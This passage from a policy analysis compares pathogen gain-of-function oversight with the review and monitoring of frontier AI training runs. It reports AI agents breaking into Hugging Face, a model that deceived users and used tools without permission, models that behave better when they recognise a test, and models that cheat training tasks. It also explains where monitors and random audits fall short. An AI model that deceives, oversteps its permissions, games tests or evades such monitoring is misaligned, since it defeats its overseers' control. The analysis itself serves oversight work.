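| No definition of the trigger | Experts must expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome | No number, and no rule about which parent virus to compare |
| Anonymous reviewers | The body must provide members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts | No explicit duty to publish the names |
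| Little information about decisions | A public report each year on the body's advice | The body may leave out sensitive details |
| No check on projects that nobody referred | Random audits of up to 25% of negative statements a year | No minimum |
| No single body for high-containment laboratories | No such body | The 2009 recommendation still stands |

The policy calls the new panel an "independent third-party review body", which somewhat exaggerates its independence. The funding agencies set it up, government officials may sit on it, and it can only make recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the project. The panel is still more independent than P3CO in one useful respect, because it can audit projects that no agency referred.

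The Boston experiment would be harder to overlook under this policy, since the university would have to assess it regardless of who funded it. But if the university again used its own money, it would not need the review body's approval and could report the project in its next annual return. It would also still have to decide whether to compare the chimera with Omicron or with the early strain.

NIH had already tried something like the policy's 24-hour duty to stop and report in its grant for EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus project. P3CO did not apply to that project because NIH judged that nobody had shown the bat viruses could infect people. But after a progress report described new SARS-like chimeras, NIH required the researchers to stop if their altered viruses grew by more than a set amount.

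In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one chimera became sicker than those given the original virus. EcoHealth disputed this. The episode suggests that a duty to report is weak if the funder waits for the researcher to recognise the problem. But NIH's condition had the advantage over the new rule of giving the researchers a measurable point at which to stop. The new review body could recommend similar limits for each project it approves.

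### Researchers' objections

Virologists raised objections when NSABB discussed its draft in public. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2023), Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University said that the largest new viral threats come from nature and that delays could hold up antiviral drugs. He was especially worried about ending the exemption for surveillance, which scientists need to find new variants quickly. Kari Debbink of Johns Hopkins University warned against rules that would cut ties with foreign researchers who don't work under American standards, because those ties help the world respond to outbreaks.

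Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, supported the draft's focus on what an experiment could produce and its call for enough money to make the rules work. His reasoning partly answers Kamil, because a surveillance project that only collects and sequences viruses should need little review. Calling a project surveillance would not make it safer if it also altered the viruses. Kamil may well be right that nature is the larger threat, but that doesn't show that reviewing a few experiments does more harm than good.

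Delay is a stronger objection. NIH first funded both of the 2018 influenza projects in 2013. The October 2014 pause halted the disputed experiments, and NIAID did not release money for them again until 2019. The pause, not P3CO, caused most of that gap. The 90-day target should help, but the policy sets no penalty for missing it and has no general exemption for surveillance or vaccine work. Work qualifies for the fast route only if its benefits exceed its risks and it is either critical to national security or a necessary response to a declared emergency. A laboratory studying an unfamiliar virus before anyone declares an emergency may have to wait.

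The policy's paperwork will also affect many more people than P3CO's did. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must give researchers annual training on DGOF research, keep records of it and appoint an official to certify applications. One passage requires all of them to set up a review committee, but another requires this only of institutions whose work could become DGOF research. It is therefore unclear whether a small college that studies harmless bacteria would need one. NSABB had recommended financial and technical help for institutions, but the policy promises only guidance and unspecified "resources".

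Restrictions may lead some researchers to move such experiments to countries or companies with looser rules, according to the Congressional Research Service, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. Supporters of the older system argued that existing policies were enough because so few projects involved enhanced pandemic pathogens. Critics could argue that the number was small because funders were missing cases.

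The random audits could help settle that argument. Suppose auditors checked 400 negative statements chosen at random and found eight for projects that researchers should have declared. The estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. At that rate, 10,000 statements would include about 200 missed projects. If the auditors found almost none, the government would have good grounds for exempting low-risk laboratories from some paperwork.

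The audits would be weaker as a deterrent. Even if the body checked the full 25%, a false statement would have a three-in-four chance of escaping selection that year. A scientist who made three false statements would have about a 58% chance of having at least one selected (1 − 0.75³), and the auditor would still have to spot the error. The policy allows the body to do no audits, and the annual public report has to cover the body's recommendations but not its audit results.

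## Reviewing frontier training runs before and during training

GAO could judge P3CO because Congress lets it read government files. No American auditor has a similar right to see how an AI company decides to start or continue a training run. Outsiders therefore depend on what companies disclose and on the few reviewers they have given access.

The disclosures became much fuller after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Most concern reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

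### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. A training run fits that description poorly because the system is still changing and its context of use is not yet settled. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

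Much of the proposed evidence concerns how the company has set up the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical recommendations. Developers should check training tasks for ways to score well by cheating, and penalise models that exploit them. They should attack their own test environments with saved copies of the model in training, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop.

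Senior managers would then review the document. They would include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give the people who want the run a personal reason to take its risks seriously, much as liability does for university administrators. But all the reviewers work for the company, which gains if the run succeeds.

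thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. He would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that one layer of management doesn't hold all of them. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, and doubts that the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. His worry about listing risks one by one is that the list may be incomplete, and biologists' list of seven dangerous outcomes has the same weakness.

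### OpenAI's three stages

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process with three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Its protections change as it gains access to more systems:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Known review requirements |
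|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | An approved safety case for every job that runs a model as an AI agent |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, staff messages, company code and infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, system controls and monitoring | For Astra, alignment tests before wider internal use |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Much the same, adapted to customers' use | Adequate safeguards for any model at the High level |

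Some of these details come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which describes what models can reach once employees use them, and from Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which mentions the tests for Astra.

OpenAI is less definite about who conducts the staged reviews. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The group is therefore advisory, as P3CO's reviewers were, and the organisation that wants to proceed makes the final decision.

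Some evidence suggests that these reviews can stop work. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded the limits of its assigned tasks. According to the Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI hoped to continue training from the same base model, so the cancellation did not end the line of work that produced Astra.

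### How quickly a run can stop

A training run needs monitoring as well as advance approval because hazards can appear between review meetings. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

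Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, carries out the stop. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a researcher's job receives an identification number and must present it with every request for model output. If a monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that if Control Room fails, the jobs that depend on it also stop.

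The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. Under the August targets, a model could have acted for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal. OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

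### Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI's safety case concerns a particular run or job, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's models and safeguards on a given date. For each threat, such as a new biological weapon, Anthropic describes how the harm could occur, what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how large it judges the remaining risk to be. It also considers future models and argues that its existence as a frontier developer brings benefits. Reviewers of a pathogen experiment also weigh benefits, but those of a single project, which are easier to question than the benefits of a whole company.

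The August report covered the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two of its disclosures. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it revealed that filters against biological and chemical weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. Publishing such an embarrassing fact reflects well on the company. But the filters were a central part of the ASL-3 safeguards, so the lapse is also evidence that a company can announce a protection and leave a large gap in it for most of a year.

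Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic. The February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The risk may still have been very low, but the review gave readers a good reason to be less confident in Anthropic's conclusion. METR had no power to make Anthropic withdraw the claim.

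SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews the chemical and biological part. It published a pilot review of an earlier report and by October was working on the unredacted chapter of the August one, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A specialist who has read everything can at least say whether the conclusion follows, which is hard for readers of the public version because they can't tell whether a missing passage contains dangerous instructions or weak evidence.

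Reviewing periodic reports leaves the time between reports uncovered. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent critique, found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its unpublished evidence on that model's chemical and biological risk. It considered such a check especially important because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident than before. It recommended reviews like SecureBio's for every major release.

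### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. The company explained that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, since some information would help attackers or competitors. According to CNA, six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

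METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly object to the removals without revealing those details. This compromise is useful because readers learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks it should be. The terms seem to have improved during negotiations, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

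OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their scope, which is narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Host and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Employee-like access, publication without approval |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited access, publication only with approval |
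| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports with possible redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results about internal-only models |
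| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Two of the OpenAI projects directly concern training. METR can test copies of the model saved at different points in a run, so it may find behaviour that the company's monitors missed. Transluce will see safety-case documents, though it will mainly study the tests behind them.

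thezvi welcomes the agreements but denies that they fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. None has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it may publish the finding only if OpenAI formally confirms it, although Apollo may disclose a refusal. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and nobody could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Balesni and his colleagues had a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

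In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, even with that access. They would receive as many documents as employees do while also designing their own tests, so some material would go unread. He notes that large banks host whole teams of resident examiners. A bank also can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation still has a reason to avoid offending it.

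### What the law requires

Most legal duties begin when a model reaches the public. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

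These powers are much stronger than an embedded evaluator's, but they would rarely stop a training run. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, but it does not have to request permission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, therefore applies to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

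Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315. By then, companies that release a new model every few months will have completed many more training runs. California's legislature passed two related bills in 2026. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors' independence and transparency. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports all three measures but would prefer Congress to set a national standard.

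OpenAI's proposal for a national standard relies on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replies that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. There are too many American laboratories working with viruses for an agency to place a permanent inspector in each, but it could place a team in each frontier AI company if it could recruit people who understood the work.

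### A training run in the pathogen procedure

Suppose a company has a model that writes software well. The company plans to train it for eight weeks with reinforcement learning to make it better at long projects. The model will attempt about 100 million tasks as an AI agent in closed environments, and programs will score its work. If this training run were a virus experiment, it would go through five steps under the July 2026 policy.

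#### Attestation

The research lead would first state in writing whether the run could produce a dangerous result. The company can easily copy this step, and the managers who sign OpenAI's safety cases already do something similar. The lead can truthfully describe the starting model, the tasks, the scoring and the isolation of the test environment.

The statement would have less force than a virologist's, because a research lead who misleads the chief scientist risks a poor performance review, whereas a university that knowingly makes a false statement to a federal funder risks triple damages. A statute could give it similar force by requiring the company to file the statement with a regulator and penalising falsehoods.

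#### Classification

A reviewer would next decide whether the run belonged in a restricted category. For pathogens, the test is whether experts would expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of seven outcomes. The company can also name some outcomes of its run, such as a model that can attack well-defended computers without help. But training on long software projects may well improve that ability, as may almost any other frontier run, so the category would be as unselective as the dual-use label.

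Other outcomes are hard to name in advance. GPT-6.1 Astra's developers discovered through testing that the model tended to use outside tools without permission. They could have listed "exceeds its instructions" beforehand, but that phrase covers everything from an unwanted email to an attack on another company.

Reviewers can classify a training run more easily by its starting model than by predicting its results. For example, OpenAI requires its full monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Biologists can similarly choose containment for an altered virus based on its parent strain.

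#### Independent review

An outside body would then assess the plan. The pathogen policy gives its review body 90 days where practicable, but this run lasts only 56 days. The company might accept such a delay once a year for its largest run, but it would be less willing to do so for each change to the training tasks, which staff may make several times in a run.

Finding qualified reviewers would be harder still. A virologist at another university can judge an influenza proposal because many laboratories use the same methods. Most experts on frontier reinforcement learning work for AI developers, and they would learn a competitor's secrets by reviewing its run. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a common standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could pool their expertise, but the industry itself would have created it. For now, embedded evaluators come closest to independent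 expert review, but they have no authority to refuse a run.

#### Stop rule

A virologist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop work and report it within 24 hours. This rule transfers well to frontier training runs, because software monitors them constantly and Control Room can halt a run far more quickly than a laboratory could respond.

Stopping a training run does not undo what the model has learned, because the latest weights remain on the company's servers. The company can return to an earlier copy, as a virologist can return to a frozen sample of the original strain. It also has to find out where the newer copy has gone, because the problem may have spread if staff have already used that copy to write code or produce training data for another model. 杨 reports that OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for developers to be able to trace every later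 use of a misaligned model's output.

#### Audit of negatives

The last step is to check projects that researchers declared harmless. Random audits of up to a quarter of these declarations suit pathogen research, where there may be thousands. Suppose the frontier AI companies made 40 declarations in a year and auditors checked ten. Even if nine of the 40 were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance that auditors would miss all nine. With so few declarations, auditors should read them all.

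Random audits make more sense inside the run. The monitors will leave most of the 100 million attempts unflagged, and an evaluator can read a random sample of those. If a sample of 3,000 contains no misbehaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged attempts contain any. That could still leave about 100,000 attempts with misbehaviour. Random sampling can therefore show whether the monitors miss common misbehaviour, but it can't rule out a single successful escape, so evaluators also need to search for rare misbehaviour and try to provoke it.

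### Checkpoints with conditions fixed beforehand

The obvious solution is to divide the run into stages and decide in advance what conditions must be met before each one begins. Developers already save copies of a model during training and could pause for review at those points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically already provided for testing during training and a halt if safeguards proved inadequate.

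In the eight-week example, the company could pause training every two weeks. It would write down the tests, the results that would end or delay the run, and who decides. It might continue only if the model had never left its test environment, its written reasoning still showed what it was doing, and it broke into no more than a set share of simulated companies. NIH set a similar condition when it limited how much EcoHealth Alliance's altered viruses could grow, and it didn't have to predict exactly what the viruses would become.

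A numerical limit is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. Suppose a run must stop if the model succeeds in at least ten of 50 simulated break-ins, because the company considers a success rate of 20% too high. A model with a true rate of 25% would pass about 16% of the time, while one with a true rate of 15% would fail about 21% of the time. With 500 attempts and the same 20% limit, the more dangerous model would pass less than 1% of the time. Companies can repeat a computer test many times, but a laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen could take longer than the whole training run. Companies would therefore need to set the limits on quick tests low enough to leave a margin for what slower trials might reveal.

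The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's proposed limits on test recognition address this, but a developer can count only the cases it detects. A model could also pass a test at the end of week four and become dangerous in week five, so continuous monitoring has to cover the time between checkpoints. This is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the model use being monitored.

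Fixed conditions don't help with hazards nobody listed. A catch-all condition would provide some protection by pausing the run if the model does something staff can't explain, until they can explain it. But people who want to finish the run may accept a weak explanation, so an outside evaluator with no stake in the schedule would be better placed to judge it.

The company could also weaken the conditions during the run, as Anthropic can redefine its own thresholds. Some revisions are sensible, since the first results may show that a test was badly designed. To keep that flexibility, a developer could give its embedded evaluator the original conditions before the run starts and let the evaluator publish every later change, with dangerous details removed. METR's current terms at Anthropic might already allow this. OpenAI would need a new agreement, because none of its four evaluators checks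 whether the company keeps its commitments.

Publishing the result would embarrass a company that ignored a failed checkpoint, but the company could continue the training run. Under a stronger rule, outside inspectors could pause the run and use a reserved share of its computing power for their tests, and the company could appeal. This would require legislation or, if competition law allowed it, a contract between the companies.

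Shared checkpoints would make it easier for a company to pause, since it would know that its competitors faced the same conditions. OpenAI has proposed something similar, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive levels of capability, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. The first check would concern how easily people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

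## Calculating the risk of an experiment or a model

Setting a limit for stopping a training run, or deciding whether a virus experiment may go ahead, requires some idea of how large the risk is. Influenza researchers have tried hardest to quantify it. In 2014 and 2015, specialists on opposite sides of the gain-of-function debate started from the same American accident reports and produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

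### The formula for enhanced influenza

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended that October's pause in funding and offered an illustrative calculation for work on a deadly, easily spread influenza strain. It multiplies three numbers:

Expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

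American laboratories registered to hold select agents had reported four infections at BSL-3 in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In simple models, the chance that such an infection would spread out of control ranged from 5% to 60%. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of people, and the world's population was about 7 billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate. They assumed that the share of infected people who would die was between 1%, for a much weakened strain, and 60%, close to the rate among known human cases of H5N1.

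The formula's lowest inputs give 0.002 × 0.05 × 17 million, or about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The highest give 0.002 × 0.6 × 1.6 billion, or about 1.9 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's published range is 2,000 to 1.4 million. Their article puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but this must be a mistake, because their inputs produce 17 million and only that number fits their total. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of the debate that repeats the 2 million figure.

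These totals are averages over very unlikely events. By the same figures, a laboratory would operate for an average of 800 to 10,000 years before it started a pandemic.

Even the estimated infection rate depends heavily on whose records one uses. NIAID's own BSL-3 laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have roughly a 10% chance of an infection each year, fifty times the figure from the select agent reports.

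### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, whose laboratory produced one of the two H5N1 strains that spread between ferrets, objected that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, and received a matching vaccine. After any possible exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier adjusted the calculation for each precaution and concluded that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

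| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection per laboratory-year | About 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.12% | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure of his own |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 to 1.9 million | Below 0.05, even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest death toll |

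Fouchier thought the assumed death tolls unrealistic too, partly because doctors never see many mild cases of H5N1. But the dispute over deaths matters much less than the dispute over probabilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest and highest tolls differ by a factor of about 100, and the probabilities by a factor of 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), went through Fouchier's adjustments and disputed nearly all of them:

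| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | Nobody has shown that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Count people with access, ten of them at Erasmus | About 3.4 | Some people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Allow for airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
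| Allow for vaccination | About 3 | The accident reports already include many vaccinated workers |
| Allow for antiviral drugs | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Assume that a treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Assume that quarantine leaves one contact at most | 100 | Somebody has to notice the infection |
| Assume that the virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

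The factor of 10 and the two factors of 100 cause most of the gap. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400, which is still large but within the range of an ordinary scientific disagreement. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how effective the individual biosafety measures were, and called his factor of 10 conservative.

Fouchier also took zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below one in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that zero events in a given number of years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three divided by that number. That upper limit is 0.15% a year here, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. The limit should be higher still, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that worked only with bacteria.

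Multiplying the factors together is also a problem because one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In three incidents at CDC in 2014, workers sent material out of BSL-3 containment, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated, so the people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. If one infection in 20 went unnoticed and spread as readily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assume, the overall chance of spread would be at least 0.25% to 3%, a thousand times Fouchier's estimate, even if quarantine worked perfectly for the other 19.

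Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger argument, though Fouchier was right that precautions like his deserve some credit. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed, and left impartial assessors to decide how much. Their own range of risk estimates was too wide to settle much, and they listed reasons why it might be too high as well as too low.

*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic et al., 2015) somewhat clarified one disputed input, how well ferret experiments predict transmission in people. It compared 240 estimates of how often an infected ferret or person passes influenza to a contact. Differences in transmission between influenza subtypes in ferrets explained 66% of the differences in people. Ferret results are therefore informative, but an average across subtypes is weak evidence about one altered strain.

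### What the Gryphon assessment settled

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific. Over eight months, Gryphon's analysts modelled the ways a virus could escape a laboratory, the chance that local health authorities would fail to contain it, and its spread around the world. They interviewed laboratory staff and public health officials where the scientific literature had gaps.

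NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) summarises the results, which compare altered viruses with natural ones. A strain that spread like pandemic influenza and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would pose less risk than the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on a small group of experiments.

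Gryphon also found that containment could offset some of the added hazard. Its models predicted that work with pandemic influenza at BSL-3 would cause about a tenth as many laboratory infections as work with seasonal influenza at BSL-2. They also predicted that only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, even with the most contagious influenza viruses.

Gryphon thought theft deserved as much attention as accidents. If someone secretly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal that from accidents, because the victim would not have the health checks and isolation procedures that laboratory workers have. Lipsitch and Inglesby's formula leaves out deliberate misuse, although they wanted a full assessment to include it.

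NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not supply it because too little data existed on human error in laboratories. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that human error was the largest source of risk in their models, but they found only one set of error rates measured in biological workplaces and borrowed the rest from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. This finding counts against Fouchier's calculation, which depends heavily on equipment and procedures to reduce the risk.

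A relative estimate can rank experiments but can't show whether the riskiest one is acceptable. If an altered virus were ten times as risky as its natural parent, the increase would matter little if the parent's risk were one in a billion, but a great deal if it were one in 1,000. Ritterson and Casagrande say the missing baseline distracted people from the policy questions. They proposed spending $5 million a year, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget at the time, on biosafety research and accident tracking.

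*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates the absolute risk of a pandemic caused by research. It attributes to Gryphon's report a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in American research. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, reaching 0.016% to 0.8%. That may be a reasonable guess, but it is much more definite than Gryphon said its data could support.

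### Whether the benefits are large enough

Fouchier argued that nature is the greater danger, since influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. Even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the risk per laboratory, it would take nearly 30 laboratories to match that rate. But the risk from an experiment is added to the natural risk, so the comparison supports the research only if the results make natural pandemics less likely or less deadly.

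How many deaths a laboratory's research must prevent to offset its risk depends almost entirely on whose risk estimate one accepts. Suppose a natural pandemic kills 17 million people every 30 years, an average of about 560,000 a year. Under Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory would offset its risk if each year's work prevented 0.3% of one year's deaths. Under their highest estimate, it would not offset its risk even if it prevented all of them. Under Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough.

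There is little agreement on what the benefits have been. The eight specialists GAO interviewed split evenly over vaccines and treatments, and the conclusions of the publications it reviewed also differed. The evidence was thin, since seven of the 11 publications in GAO's literature search were commentaries and only two were research articles. GAO also drew on policy reports, and it did not choose the specialists to be representative.

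In one of the more persuasive examples, two studies from 2013 and 2015 helped to show, years before COVID-19, that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. However, GAO counted only the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern, because the 2013 team had isolated a natural virus.

Surveillance is the use that defenders of the ferret experiments cite most directly. CDC specialists reported sending teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples there carried mutations that ferret experiments had identified. This shows officials use the results, but Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than others. The same mutation can have different effects in different viruses, and nobody has identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began.

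Lipsitch and Inglesby also object to comparing an experiment with doing nothing. The same money could pay for safer virology, better surveillance or vaccine development, so the relevant benefit is what the risky experiment adds beyond those alternatives. They accept that the experiment might lead to an unforeseen discovery, but so might the work that replaced it. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer but also less useful for predicting pandemics. Fouchier answered that an animal model can teach the basic biology of transmission without predicting exactly what will happen in people. That is reasonable, but such knowledge helps less directly to prevent a pandemic.

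### Risk ratings for AI models

AI developers cannot copy the influenza formula, because they have no record comparable to the four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. A year of frontier development would also be a poor unit for counting, because a company may replace its most capable model several times in that period, whereas the work of a BSL-3 laboratory changes little from year to year.

AI companies describe most catastrophic risks in words. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and can't combine the ratings of several companies. Anyone who accepts a numerical estimate of the risk from one pathogen laboratory can at least multiply it by the number of laboratories.

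Biological misuse allows a partial calculation:

Added deaths per year = attempted attacks per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per successful attack

This version leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because a model was available. Nobody has good figures for the number of attempts, because it depends on intentions that people hide. But researchers can study the difference in brackets, which they call "uplift", for at least some steps of an attack by giving a model to one group of people and not to another.

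### Trials of how much models help novices

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early trials that tested planning. In the first, students without scientific training used models to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show what the models had added.

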